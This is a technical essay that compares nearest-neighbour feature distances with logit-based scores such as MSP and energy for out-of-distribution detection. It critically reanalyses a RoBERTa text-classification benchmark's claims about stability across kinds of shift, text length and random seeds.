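# Nearest-neighbour distances and logit scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs: which is more stable?

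## What the two kinds of score measure

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input to a trained classifier comes from the same distribution as the training data (in-distribution, or ID) or not (out-of-distribution, or OOD). A detector gives each input a score and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. Logit-based scores use only the logits, the numbers from which the classifier computes its answer. Feature-based scores compare the classifier's internal representation of the input with its representations of the training data. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on text classifiers. Its results suggested that a feature-based score, the distance to nearby training examples, is more stable when topic, style or length changes. Whether that is right depends on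 what each score responds to and what "stable" means.

A classifier's last step spreads a total probability of one over its training classes, whatever the input, so it needs a detector to flag inputs that belong to none of them. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. They worried that classifiers could fail silently, for example when a diagnosis model confidently labels a case that should have gone to a doctor.

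Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, trace the problem to the "closed-world assumption" that training, testing and run-time data all follow one distribution. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign falls outside the conditions covered by the engineers' safety case. A rare European sign with only a few training images falls within them, but the model may never have learned it. They want run-time monitoring to catch both. In the document-processing system Baran and colleagues consider, flagged texts go to a human reviewer, so a missed OOD text gets a wrong label and a false alarm wastes the reviewer's time.

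### From an input to its logits

Take one input *x*, an image or a text. The network's layers turn it into a vector φ(*x*), its features (for text, usually called its embedding). A final linear layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number per class, the logits:

$$f(x) = W\phi(x) + b$$

Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum.

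Both steps lose information. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses a network with 512 features, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ten logits cannot preserve all 512 numbers, so the features can move along at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. Softmax also loses the overall level of the logits, since adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change any probability.

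### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline. They noted that it is a poor measure of confidence by itself, since a classifier gave random noise a probability of 91%. But a detector only needs to rank inputs, and in their experiments unfamiliar inputs tended to get lower values than correctly classified ones.

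Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed to keep the level that softmax throws away. Their energy is low for familiar inputs; with the sign turned round, so that higher means more in-distribution, the energy score is

$$\mathrm{Energy}(x) = \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

This is a smooth version of the largest logit. Taking the logarithm of MSP gives the relation between the two scores:

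$$\log \mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_c f_c(x) - \mathrm{Energy}(x)$$

Liu and colleagues argue that both terms on the right of this identity tend to be higher for ID inputs, so the subtraction cancels much of the signal and leaves only the gaps between the logits. Suppose a two-class model gives one input the logits (11, 6) and another (7, 2). The gap is 5 and MSP is 0.993 for both inputs, but the energy scores are about 11.0 and 7.0.

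They give a real example of this. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave one CIFAR-10 photograph a softmax confidence of 1.0, and gave an image from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, a confidence of 0.99. The energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. By the identity above, the largest logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1, so they account for nearly all of the difference in energy. An energy threshold of 9 separates the two images with a margin of about 2 on each side. An MSP threshold would have to lie between 0.99 and 1.0, and would then also reject every CIFAR-10 photograph that the network classified with a probability of 0.98.

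Two images can illustrate a mechanism but can't show how often it occurs. Liu and colleagues' argument that training raises the energy score of ID data also has a gap. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it too stays the same when a constant is added to all the logits. Whether familiar inputs end up with a higher logit level therefore needs to be checked for each network.

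### Scores from the features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went back one layer. They compute the mean feature vector μ of each class over the training data, and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. A new input's score is its negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

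$$\mathrm{Maha}(x) = \max_c \, -(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives a deviation more weight in directions where the training features vary less.

The formula models the features of each class as Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues give a reason to expect this. If the features of every class follow a Gaussian with a shared covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax over linear logits. Probabilities of that form do not imply Gaussian features, and Lee and colleagues conclude only that the features of a softmax classifier "might" be Gaussian. Their full method also perturbs the input slightly and combines several layers. A recent variant, *Mahalanobis++* (2025), scales all feature vectors to length one before fitting the means and the covariance, which removes the influence of the vectors' length.

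Sun and colleagues do without the clouds. They pass every training example through the network, divide its feature vector by its length and store the result. These stored vectors are the reference set. A new input gets the same treatment, and the detector sorts the stored vectors by their Euclidean distance to it and takes the distance to the *k*-th nearest:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad z = \phi(x)/\lVert \phi(x) \rVert$$

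A smaller KNN distance indicates a more familiar input, so the score is the negative distance, −*r*ₖ. Sun and colleagues use *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10 and *k* = 1,000 for ImageNet, a far larger image collection with a thousand classes. With *k* this large, one odd training example cannot make the inputs near it look familiar, because an input needs *k* stored neighbours close by.

Feature vectors are divided by their length because ID inputs tend to have longer vectors than OOD inputs, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in almost the same direction. Raw distances can therefore make ID inputs look far from their neighbours. After the division, every vector has length one, and the distance between two vectors depends only on the angle between them. It ranges from 0 when they point in the same direction to 2 when they point in opposite directions.

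| Score | Computed from | Stored besides the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | logits | a threshold |
| Energy | logits | a threshold |
| Mahalanobis distance | features | class means, shared covariance, a threshold |
| KNN distance | length-normalised features | one vector per reference example, *k*, a threshold |

The storage required differs by orders of magnitude. For the ImageNet network of Sun and colleagues, with 2,048 features and about 1.2 million training images, the full reference set contains about 2.5 billion numbers, or 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. The Mahalanobis distance needs about 6 million numbers for its means and covariance. Sun and colleagues also ran their detector with a random 1% of the training images, which cuts the reference set to about 25 million numbers. Using a subset requires choosing which examples to keep, a choice that logit-based scores do not involve.

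### The threshold and the measures

Sun et al. and Liu et al. both set the threshold using only ID data. This means scoring held-out ID examples and picking the value that 95% of the scores exceed. The method is convenient because nobody knows in advance what OOD inputs will turn up, but the threshold controls only the rate of false alarms. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), ID data are enough to fix a tolerable false-alarm rate, but trading false alarms against misses would take OOD data.

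Researchers collect OOD datasets for evaluation and mainly report two numbers. AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores as more in-distribution than a random OOD input. 100% means perfect separation, 50% is chance, and anything below 50% means the detector tends to score OOD inputs as more in-distribution than ID inputs. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

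AUROC averages over all possible thresholds. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that a deployed detector works at one threshold, so the false alarms that matter are the ones at that threshold. AUROC and FPR95 can rank the same two scores differently. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, Liu and colleagues found that replacing MSP with energy cut FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but also lowered AUROC slightly, from 91.9% to 91.0%.

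The names of the measures can also be misleading. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat ID inputs as the "positive" class and others OOD inputs, so "FPR at 95%" can mean two different quantities, although AUROC is the same under either convention. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, report FAR95, the share of ID inputs that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. This is a sensible measure, but it can't safely be compared with an FPR95.

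### Two inputs on which the scores disagree

A simple example shows what each kind of score can miss. Suppose a network has two features, (*x*, *y*), and two classes with logits (*x*, −*x*), so *y* does not affect the logits. The training features lie near (5, 0) for one class and near (−5, 0) for the other.

| Features | Logits | MSP | Energy | KNN distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0), a typical training point | (5, −5) | 0.99995 | 5.0 | 0 |
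| (5, 6) | (5, −5) | 0.99995 | 5.0 | 0.85 |
| (0.5, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0 |

The input (5, 6) has the same logits as a training point, so no threshold on MSP, energy or any other function of the logits can reject the input and accept the training point. The input's direction, however, differs from that of the training features. Dividing (5, 6) by its length, about 7.8, gives (0.64, 0.77), which is 0.85 from the nearest normalised training features at (1, 0).

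The input (0.5, 0) gives the opposite result. It is close to the boundary between the classes, so both logit-based scores are low. If the training points scatter around their centres with a standard deviation of 1, an energy threshold that accepts 95% of them is near 3.4, far above this input's energy score of 0.81. But dividing (0.5, 0) by its length gives (1, 0), and the KNN distance is zero.

MSP and energy rank inputs in the same order in this model, because both increase with the distance of *x* from zero. Energy has an advantage only where the overall level of the logits can vary, and here the logits (*x*, −*x*) always sum to zero. The KNN distance misses (0.5, 0) because the features are normalised. A Mahalanobis distance on the raw features, with the same scatter in both directions, would flag both (5, 6) and (0.5, 0), which are six and four and a half standard deviations from the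 nearest class mean, respectively. It would also miss (0.5, 0) if the features were normalised first. The length of the feature vector therefore carries information that the logits partly retain and the normalised distance discards, and a distance that keeps this information can detect inputs near the decision boundary.

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, built a similar pair of two-dimensional datasets and used the unnormalised distance to the nearest training point. In the first dataset, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the decision boundary. MSP is higher on them than on ID points, so its AUROC is 0%, while the distance reaches 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie next to the boundary, close to a few stray ID points. MSP reaches 100% there, but the distance reaches only 32.5% because the stray points give the nearby OOD points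 small distances. So the distance can fail for a reason unrelated to normalisation.

This geometry does not determine how often real inputs resemble one case or the other. Features can move in 502 directions without changing the CIFAR-10 logits, but whether the features of OOD images do so depends on the network and the images.

### Kinds of shift

The two axes of the toy model correspond to two kinds of feature that Arora, Huang and He distinguish in text. Semantic features depend on the label, while background features have the same distribution for every label. In a film review, the words of praise or blame are semantic and the genre is background. Semantic shift occurs when an input belongs to a class that the model never learned, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. Background shift changes the source, style or domain but not the classes. For example,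 a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews may receive book reviews, where "best" still signals approval but "book" has replaced "movie".

Their simulation uses two Gaussian clusters with a semantic and a background axis, and the ideal classifier gives the background zero weight. The input (5, 6) is a background shift. The input (0.5, 0) has moved along the semantic axis to a place where the evidence for both classes is weak. Inputs from a new class can land there, but they can also land deep inside the region of a known class.

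Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag background shift. Under semantic shift, the correct label is not among the model's options, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that the model should make no prediction. Under background shift, a correct label is available. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large image benchmark, count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution because a dog classifier ought to recognise it anyway. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues for flagging the shift when a system is deployed at night, because its accuracy can be expected to drop even though the categories may be familiar. This choice affects comparisons between scores, since a detector that rejects the blurred dog does better in a benchmark that counts background shift as OOD, as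 the one by Baran and colleagues does, and worse under the rules of Zhang and colleagues.

Benchmarks also grade OOD data by how closely they resemble the training data, from near-OOD (similar) to far-OOD (hardly similar at all). For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use two other collections of everyday objects as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD. These grades partly overlap with the kinds of shift. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines near-OOD data as having only semantic shift and far-OOD data as also having an obvious change of domain. A good far-OOD result can therefore come from sensitivity to either the semantic shift or the change of domain.

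Zhang and colleagues could not separate near-OOD from far-OOD datasets by meaning for ImageNet, because its thousand classes leave little that is clearly unrelated. They instead sorted the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them, so detectors do worse on near-OOD data by construction. Baran and colleagues sort their texts by human judgement. For a classifier of news headlines, they count other news topics and tweets as near, and reviews of films, hotels and restaurants as far. They put texts in other languages in a third group, called distinct.

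### What "stable" can mean

The word covers at least four properties, and a detector can have one without the others.

The most obvious sense of stability is a small spread in performance between datasets, but this isn't enough to make a detector good. A detector with an AUROC of 70% on each of three datasets is steadier than one with 99%, 95% and 82%, but worse on all three. The ranking of methods can also vary between datasets. Tajwar and colleagues compared MSP, the Mahalanobis distance and a refinement of MSP called ODIN on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and no method beat either of the others on all 16.

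For safety, a good worst case usually matters more than a small spread. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set the threshold of an ODIN detector for CIFAR-10 so that it rejected 5% of ID images. At that threshold, it missed 4.3% of the OOD images from one dataset, 11.4% from another and 50.9% from SVHN. Many benchmarks would report only the mean, about 22%, which is not close to any of the three rates.

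A third property is small variation between training runs. Random seeds determine a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples, and networks that classify equally well can differ as detectors. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained the same architecture on ImageNet five times, with accuracies between 74.25% and 74.46%. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the FPR95 of the energy score ranged from 52.9% to 60.9%, and that of RankFeat, a feature-based method, from 46.6% to 84.7%. The energy score's FPR95 was more than 30 points lower than RankFeat's on the fourth network but 14 points higher on the fifth, so a study with one network could have found either method better. In text research, *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) notes that earlier comparisons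 mostly relied on a single model, and uses five checkpoints and three seeds instead.

The last property is a threshold whose false-alarm rate stays stable. Sampling error is part of the difficulty. If one sets a 5% threshold on 100 held-out ID examples and later ID inputs follow the same distribution, the true false-alarm rate varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.2 points. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a correction that lowers the threshold just enough to keep the rate under a chosen limit with a chosen probability.

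Extreme thresholds are more fragile. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) examines computer intrusion detectors that raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds the highest value in the validation data. For one such detector, setting the threshold from only a subsample of the validation day raised the median number of false positives from 2 to 464. The detector and its test scores had not changed, so its AUROC would have been identical.

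No correction for sample size helps once the ID inputs drift, because the held-out examples no longer represent them. The KNN distance also depends on the size of the reference set. If an operator removes reference examples but leaves *k* unchanged, the *k*-th neighbour is further from every input, ID or not, and the old threshold starts to reject inputs it used to accept.

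## The text-classification benchmark behind the claim

Baran and colleagues wrote for companies that already run a text classifier and want to add a detector to it. They therefore tested only methods that work on a finished model, with no OOD training data and no change to the model's architecture. Their results favour KNN distance over the logit-based scores. But when they call KNN more stable, they are comparing it with another method, not with the logit-based scores, and their numbers support the claim for only some meanings of "stable".

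### Models, detectors and data

Every classifier in the benchmark is RoBERTa-base, a language model pre-trained on English text, with a classification layer on top. Baran and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on each of seven datasets five times, using different random seeds, which gave 35 models. Training stopped after ten epochs (passes through the data) without improvement, or after 100 epochs at most. The resulting classifiers are competent, with average test accuracy of 82.4% on news headlines and between 89.2% and 97.5% on the other six datasets.

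The most relevant of the eight detectors are MSP, energy, KNN distance and ViM (virtual-logit matching), which combines the features with the logits. The other four are based on the classifier's last steps. ReAct truncates unusually high activations, DICE keeps only some of the final layer's weights, GradNorm measures the size of gradients in that layer, and KL-Matching compares the softmax probabilities with the average probabilities for each class. The eight don't include the Mahalanobis distance, and KNN is the only one that uses features alone, so the benchmark can't show whether an advantage of KNN extends to other feature-based scores.

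The tests fall into two scenarios. In one, the classifier learns to sort HuffPost headlines, which average 10 words, into seven topics. The OOD texts are headlines on ten other topics (also 10 words on average), tweets (30 words), texts in other languages (19 words) and three collections of reviews. IMDB contains whole film reviews (231 words), SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews (9.5 words), and Yelp contains customer reviews of businesses such as restaurants (133 words).

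The other scenario separates semantic shift from background shift. For semantic shift, Baran and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. They trained a classifier on the subtopics of computing, politics or sport and tested it on posts from the other two areas. For background shift, they trained a classifier to tell positive from negative reviews in IMDB, SST-2 or Yelp and tested it on the other two datasets. Each type of shift has six pairs of ID and OOD data.

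### The comparison behind "more stable"

After presenting the results of the second scenario, Baran and colleagues conclude that "KNN is more stable in terms of different data characteristics". The preceding sentences compare KNN with ViM, which had the highest AUROC on all six semantic pairs. The researchers note that KNN sometimes beats ViM on background shift, and that SST-2, whose texts are much shorter than those of IMDB and Yelp, causes problems when it is the training set.

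The evidence for this step is two dataset pairs. With SST-2 as training data, KNN reaches an AUROC of 87.2% on IMDB and 87.8% on Yelp, against 83.9% and 80.1% for ViM. The 3.3-point difference on IMDB is no larger than ViM's standard deviation across the five seeds, which is also 3.3. On the four background pairs with longer training texts, ViM is ahead three times and KNN once, by half a point. The passage does not mention energy or MSP, and ViM itself uses features, so we can learn little about distances versus logits from the sentence alone. Baran and colleagues are more generous to ViM in their conclusion, where they describe the performance of both KNN and ViM as stable but warn that ViM is probably sensitive to long OOD texts after training on short ones.

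The full tables provide a better case for KNN over the logit-based scores. KNN has a higher mean AUROC than both energy and MSP in all 20 tests, eight in the headline scenario and twelve in the other. These tests are not independent, because all eight headline tests use the same five models and the other twelve reuse six datasets. The lead over energy also varies widely, from 0.2 points on IMDB reviews after training on headlines to 22.6 points on Yelp after training on IMDB. Still, a higher mean AUROC in every test is a good reason to prefer KNN as the default, whether or not it is more stable.

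### Recomputing stability

Averaging the six semantic pairs and the six background pairs separately gives the following AUROCs, in per cent:

| Detector | Semantic mean | Background mean | Fall, in points | Range over background pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 96.6 | 92.3 | 4 | 84.7–98.5 |
| ViM | 98.1 | 91.2 | 7 | 80.1–99.0 |
| MSP | 93.0 | 81.9 | 11 | 75.7–91.6 |
| Energy | 95.7 | 81.3 | 14 | 74.9–91.5 |

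KNN's performance drops the least between the two kinds of shift. It beats energy by only about one point under semantic shift, but by eleven points under background shift. If "stable" means that performance holds up when the kind of shift changes, these results support the claim well.

The comparison changes more than the kind of shift, though. The newsgroup classifiers have four or five classes and about 2,000 to 3,000 training texts, while the sentiment classifiers have two classes and 25,000 to 50,000 training texts. Energy may suffer from having fewer classes. It beats MSP by 1.2 to 5.1 points on the semantic pairs, but the two scores are never more than 1.1 points apart on the background pairs. In a two-class model, the usual training loss pushes one logit up by exactly as much as it pushes the other down, so the logits tend to mirror each other. They do so in the toy model with logits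 (*x*, −*x*), where energy and MSP rank all inputs in the same order. Some of energy's 14-point fall could therefore come from the task rather than the kind of shift. A background-shift test with five or ten classes would help to settle this, but the benchmark has none.

Across the six background pairs, KNN is hardly steadier than energy. Its AUROC varies by 13.8 points from best to worst pair and energy's by 16.6, and the standard deviation is 6.3 points for both. KNN's advantage here is that its AUROC is higher overall and falls less low, with a minimum of 84.7% compared with 74.9% for energy.

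Even KNN's better worst case mostly disappears at a fixed threshold. In the FPR95 figures, which Baran and colleagues put in an appendix, KNN has a much lower average than energy over the background pairs (45.9% against 78.1%). But KNN's values run from 3.8% to 88.3%, and energy's from 58.6% to 92.8%. Energy is poor on all six pairs, whereas KNN is good on three and almost as poor as energy on the other three. With SST-2 as training data and IMDB as OOD data, KNN accepts 88.3% of the OOD reviews, more than energy (79.6%) or MSP (77.7%). The standard deviations across seeds are large on this pair, 10.9 points for KNN and 7.3 for energy, so five more seeds might reverse the order, but they would be unlikely to bring KNN's rate down to a usable level.

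With a classifier of IMDB reviews, KNN has error rates of 12.5% on SST-2 and 15.1% on Yelp, so an operator who tested it only there might reasonably have trusted it. With a classifier of SST-2 sentences, however, it lets through more than 80% of both kinds of unfamiliar review. Energy's results with the IMDB classifier would not have given the operator the same confidence.

Across the five seeds, KNN's AUROC varies less between training runs than energy's, with a smaller standard deviation in 19 of the 20 tests. With SST-2 as training data and Yelp as OOD data, the standard deviation is 0.4 points for KNN and 3.1 for energy. KNN's mean AUROC on this pair is 87.8%, so its low variation isn't explained by the limited room to vary near 100%. On the background pairs, however, KNN's FPR95 varies more than energy's, with an average standard deviation of 7.1 points compared with 5.2.

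### What the results show about text length

Baran and colleagues cite text length in explaining why SST-2 is a difficult training set. If short training texts make a detector unreliable on long ones, detectors applied to the headline classifier should have the same problem, since headlines are about as short as SST-2 sentences. But on the 231-word IMDB reviews, the headline classifier's AUROC is 99.8% with KNN, 99.6% with energy and 96.6% with MSP. Only ViM does poorly, at 90.6%, and at the usual threshold it accepts 86.5% of the reviews, compared with 2.4% for energy and 0.2% for KNN. In this scenario, the evidence on length counts mainly against ViM, consistent with the warning in the paper's conclusion, and gives no reason to think that long texts make energy unreliable.

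For energy and KNN, the short film texts are harder than the long ones. On SST-2 sentences, the headline classifier's AUROC is 92.6% with energy and 96.4% with KNN. Baran and colleagues suggest that SST-2 is difficult because its texts contain so few words. This is plausible, since a short text offers less evidence about its subject. Another possible explanation is that SST-2 sentences are similar in length to the headlines, while a 231-word review is obviously longer.

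The six background pairs show another pattern. The table below puts the pairs with shorter OOD texts first:

| Training data → OOD data | Average words | KNN AUROC | Energy AUROC | KNN FPR95 | Energy FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB → SST-2 | 231 → 9.5 | 97.8 | 84.3 | 12.5 | 68.5 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 231 → 133 | 97.5 | 74.9 | 15.1 | 92.8 |
| Yelp → SST-2 | 133 → 9.5 | 98.5 | 91.5 | 3.8 | 58.6 |
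| SST-2 → Yelp | 9.5 → 133 | 87.8 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| SST-2 → IMDB | 9.5 → 231 | 87.2 | 82.7 | 88.3 | 79.6 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 133 → 231 | 84.7 | 79.2 | 74.9 | 83.5 |

KNN does very well on all three pairs in which the OOD texts are shorter than the training texts, and much worse on all three in which they are longer. Its average FPR95 is 10.5% in the first group and 81.4% in the second, compared with 73.3% and 83.0% for energy. So nearly all of KNN's advantage in FPR95 under background shift comes from the pairs with shorter OOD texts.

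Longer texts don't always cause KNN to fail. With the headline classifier, KNN accepts only 0.2% of IMDB reviews, which are more than twenty times as long as the headlines. The size of the difference in length doesn't explain the results either. KNN's lowest AUROC, 84.7%, comes from training on Yelp and testing on IMDB, two collections of long texts whose average lengths differ by a factor of less than two. Training on IMDB and testing on Yelp gives 97.5%.

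Three datasets are too few to separate the effect of OOD texts being longer or shorter than the training texts from the effects of other differences between the datasets. IMDB has the longest texts and SST-2 the shortest, so every OOD set is shorter than the training data when a model is trained on IMDB and longer when it is trained on SST-2. An apparent effect of length may therefore be an effect of the particular training set. Training on IMDB might place its reviews close together in feature space, with other texts outside, because the reviews are whole, strongly opinionated and all about films.

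Only Yelp appears on both sides of the divide. Its classifier separates 9.5-word film sentences from Yelp reviews with an AUROC of 98.5%, but 231-word film reviews with only 84.7%. The headline classifier does better on the long film texts (99.8%) than on the short ones (96.4%). In both cases the film texts closer in length to the training data are harder to detect, and the same is true for energy and MSP. A difference in length may therefore help a detector, but the SST-2 classifier doesn't fit this pattern. KNN's FPR95 there is above 80% on reviews 14 or 24 times as long as the training texts. Neither rule fits all the pairs. Shortening the same reviews to several lengths would separate the effect of length from those of source and style, but Baran and colleagues did not run such a test.

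### Headlines made of shuffled words

One of Baran and colleagues' tests does hold length fixed. They pooled all the words from each category's headlines and reassembled them at random, keeping the number of headlines and the number of words in each. The new headlines have the original category's vocabulary but no meaning, so a person would reject them at once.

The detectors mostly accept scrambled headlines. When the words come from the seven categories the classifier was trained on, KNN has the highest AUROC of the eight detectors, at 67.6%. ViM, GradNorm, energy and ReAct all lie between 60% and 61%, MSP reaches 59.0%, and DICE and KL-Matching are close to chance. Although KNN's AUROC is 7.5 points higher than energy's, KNN is still of little use here, because at the threshold that accepts 95% of real headlines it also accepts 85.7% of the scrambled ones.

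Scrambling headlines from the ten unfamiliar categories, by contrast, makes them easier to detect. KNN rises from 80.1% on the real headlines to 88.7% on the scrambled ones, and energy from 77.6% to 84.9%. Baran and colleagues infer that their fine-tuned models behave much like a "bag of words", a model that counts which words occur and ignores their order. If a classifier can recognise a political headline from its vocabulary, a scrambled one will still produce confident logits and features near those of real political headlines. Both scores depend on what the same network has extracted from the text, so switching from one to the other can't recover information the network has discarded.

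The unscrambled headlines also help check the effect of length. Headlines on known and unfamiliar topics both average about ten words and come from the same publication, so length and source give a detector almost no help in telling them apart. On these headlines, KNN's lead over energy shrinks to 2.5 points of AUROC, with an FPR95 of 73.9% for KNN and 75.2% for energy. On tweets, which cover similar topics in a different style and are three times as long, KNN leads by 8.1 points, and the FPR95 is 34.4% for KNN and 55.7% for energy.

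### How far the numbers carry over

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) repeats one of the background pairs in a separate experiment, also fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on IMDB and using SST-2 as OOD data. After ten epochs of standard training, KNN had an AUROC of 86.5% and energy had 79.4%. Baran and colleagues also found KNN ahead, but with higher AUROCs of 97.8% and 84.3%. The two experiments differ more on KNN's FPR95, which was 74.1% in Uppaal, Hu and Li's experiment and 12.5% in Baran and colleagues'.

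Seed variation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since KNN's AUROC on this pair has a standard deviation of only 1.2 points over the five seeds. But the training and test setups also differ. Uppaal and colleagues used a lower learning rate, cut every text after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and tested on the 1,821 sentences of the official SST-2 test set, while Baran and colleagues set aside 20,000 texts from a larger version of the corpus. The length of training matters too. After one epoch, KNN reached an AUROC of 89.4%, with an FPR95 of 43.2%, and energy reached only 67.5%. KNN's lead was 22 points then and 7 after ten epochs, on the same data and with the same base model. One of KNN's best results in the benchmark therefore seems to depend a good deal on how the experiment was set up.

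Results are similar when the news corpus is split into known and unfamiliar topics. Uppaal and colleagues kept closely related topics on the same side of the split and found AUROCs of 92.4% for KNN and 86.6% for energy after ten epochs. Baran and colleagues, using their own choice of topics, found 80.1% and 77.6%. KNN scores higher in both studies, but its lead is 5.8 points in the first and only 2.5 in the second.

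The detectors' settings are another weak point. Baran and colleagues had too little computing time to tune them, so they used the values recommended in the original papers, which developed the methods on images. KNN has no single recommended number of neighbours. Sun and colleagues tried values of *k* from 1 to 5,000 and chose among them by validation. In the text experiments of Uppaal and colleagues, *k* = 1 was consistently best, and performance stayed strong until *k* reached the number of training examples per class. Beyond that point, some of an ID text's nearest neighbours must come from other classes, so its distance becomes more like that of an OOD text.

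This could matter for the newsgroup classifiers, which have only about 490 to 590 training texts per class. Sun and colleagues chose a *k* of 50 for CIFAR-10, which is below that number, but their ImageNet value of 1,000 would be well above it. The borrowed settings seem to have failed outright for DICE. With Yelp as training data and IMDB as OOD data, its AUROC is 26.8%, so it usually rates an IMDB text as more in-distribution than a Yelp text. Its low place in the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a tuned version would perform. Borrowing settings could have hurt energy less, because its basic form has no such setting to tune.

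Baran and colleagues also list their use of a single language model as a limitation. *Trust The Typical* (2026) compares energy and KNN on newer text embeddings, with toxic texts as one kind of OOD input. On six toxicity test sets, KNN's AUROC is 77% to 84% and energy's is 51% to 59%, but KNN still accepts 81% to 94% of the OOD texts at the usual threshold. On six other test sets in the same comparison, KNN's AUROC ranges from 22% to 67%, while energy's again stays close to chance, at 46% to 58%.

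## The case for nearest-neighbour distances

Baran and colleagues took KNN distance from research on images, where Sun and colleagues had proposed it a year earlier. Its supporters claim that features contain evidence about unfamiliar inputs that the logits lack, and that a search for neighbours can use this evidence without assuming what shape the familiar data have and without any examples of unfamiliar data. The experiments of Sun and colleagues support this case fairly well on CIFAR-10, but energy looks more stable in their ImageNet results with an ordinarily trained network.

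### Directions that the final layer discards

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, built an argument for feature-based scores on the directions in which features can change without changing any logit. They split a feature vector into a part that affects the logits and a part that the weight matrix multiplies to zero:

$$\phi(x) = \phi_W(x) + \phi_\perp(x), \qquad W\phi_\perp(x) = 0$$

The second part is useless for choosing between the classes, but it can still show that an input is unusual. Training images vary a lot in some directions of the feature space and hardly at all in others. An input that deviates in one of the low-variance directions is suspicious, even if its logits look ordinary.

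To test the idea, Wang and colleagues used a score called Residual, which is the length of the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training features and uses neither logits nor class labels. They applied it to a large ImageNet classifier, with Textures (photographs of surface patterns) as OOD data. Residual had an AUROC of 97.7%, compared with 81.1% for energy and 79.8% for MSP. But on iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), Residual reached 76.8%, while energy reached 84.5% and MSP 87.9%. The average residual was 8.16 on Textures and 4.65 on iNaturalist, so the directions Residual measures contained much less evidence that the iNaturalist images were OOD. Wang and colleagues suggest that detecting these images requires fine distinctions between particular classes, which Residual ignores.

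KNN distance responds to every direction in feature space, including those that don't affect the logits. But unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it weights all directions equally. A small deviation in a direction where features normally vary little may be very unusual, yet add little to the distance because ordinary variation in other directions dominates it. Because the logits discard some directions, there is good reason to use the features, but this doesn't favour KNN over other feature-based methods.

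### Neighbours instead of Gaussians

The Mahalanobis distance, which assumes Gaussian classes, can fail if a class forms two separate clusters. The class mean may then lie in the empty space between them, and an input there will look typical. KNN distance avoids this problem because such an input has no stored neighbours nearby.

Sun and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption with the Henze–Zirkler test, a standard test of whether data in many dimensions follow a normal distribution. It rejected normality for the features of each class at the 5% level. With thousands of examples per class, the test can detect departures too small to matter, so this result alone doesn't show that the Mahalanobis distance will work badly. *Mahalanobis++* gives stronger evidence from one large ImageNet network, where the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more than the fitted Gaussians predicted.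 In that network, the Mahalanobis distance tended to misclassify OOD images with short feature vectors as in-distribution.

But the remedy in that paper keeps the Gaussians and only normalises the features. Over 44 ImageNet models, the normalised Mahalanobis distance had a mean FPR95 of 34.9%, compared with 48.9% for KNN. So a Gaussian model that fits imperfectly can beat a method that assumes no shape. Dropping the Gaussian assumption also doesn't guarantee good results. Sun and colleagues tried an isolation forest, which makes no such assumption and scores an input by how few random splits of the data separate it from the rest. On a CIFAR-10 network, it had a mean FPR95 of 65.5%, compared with 11.1% for KNN.

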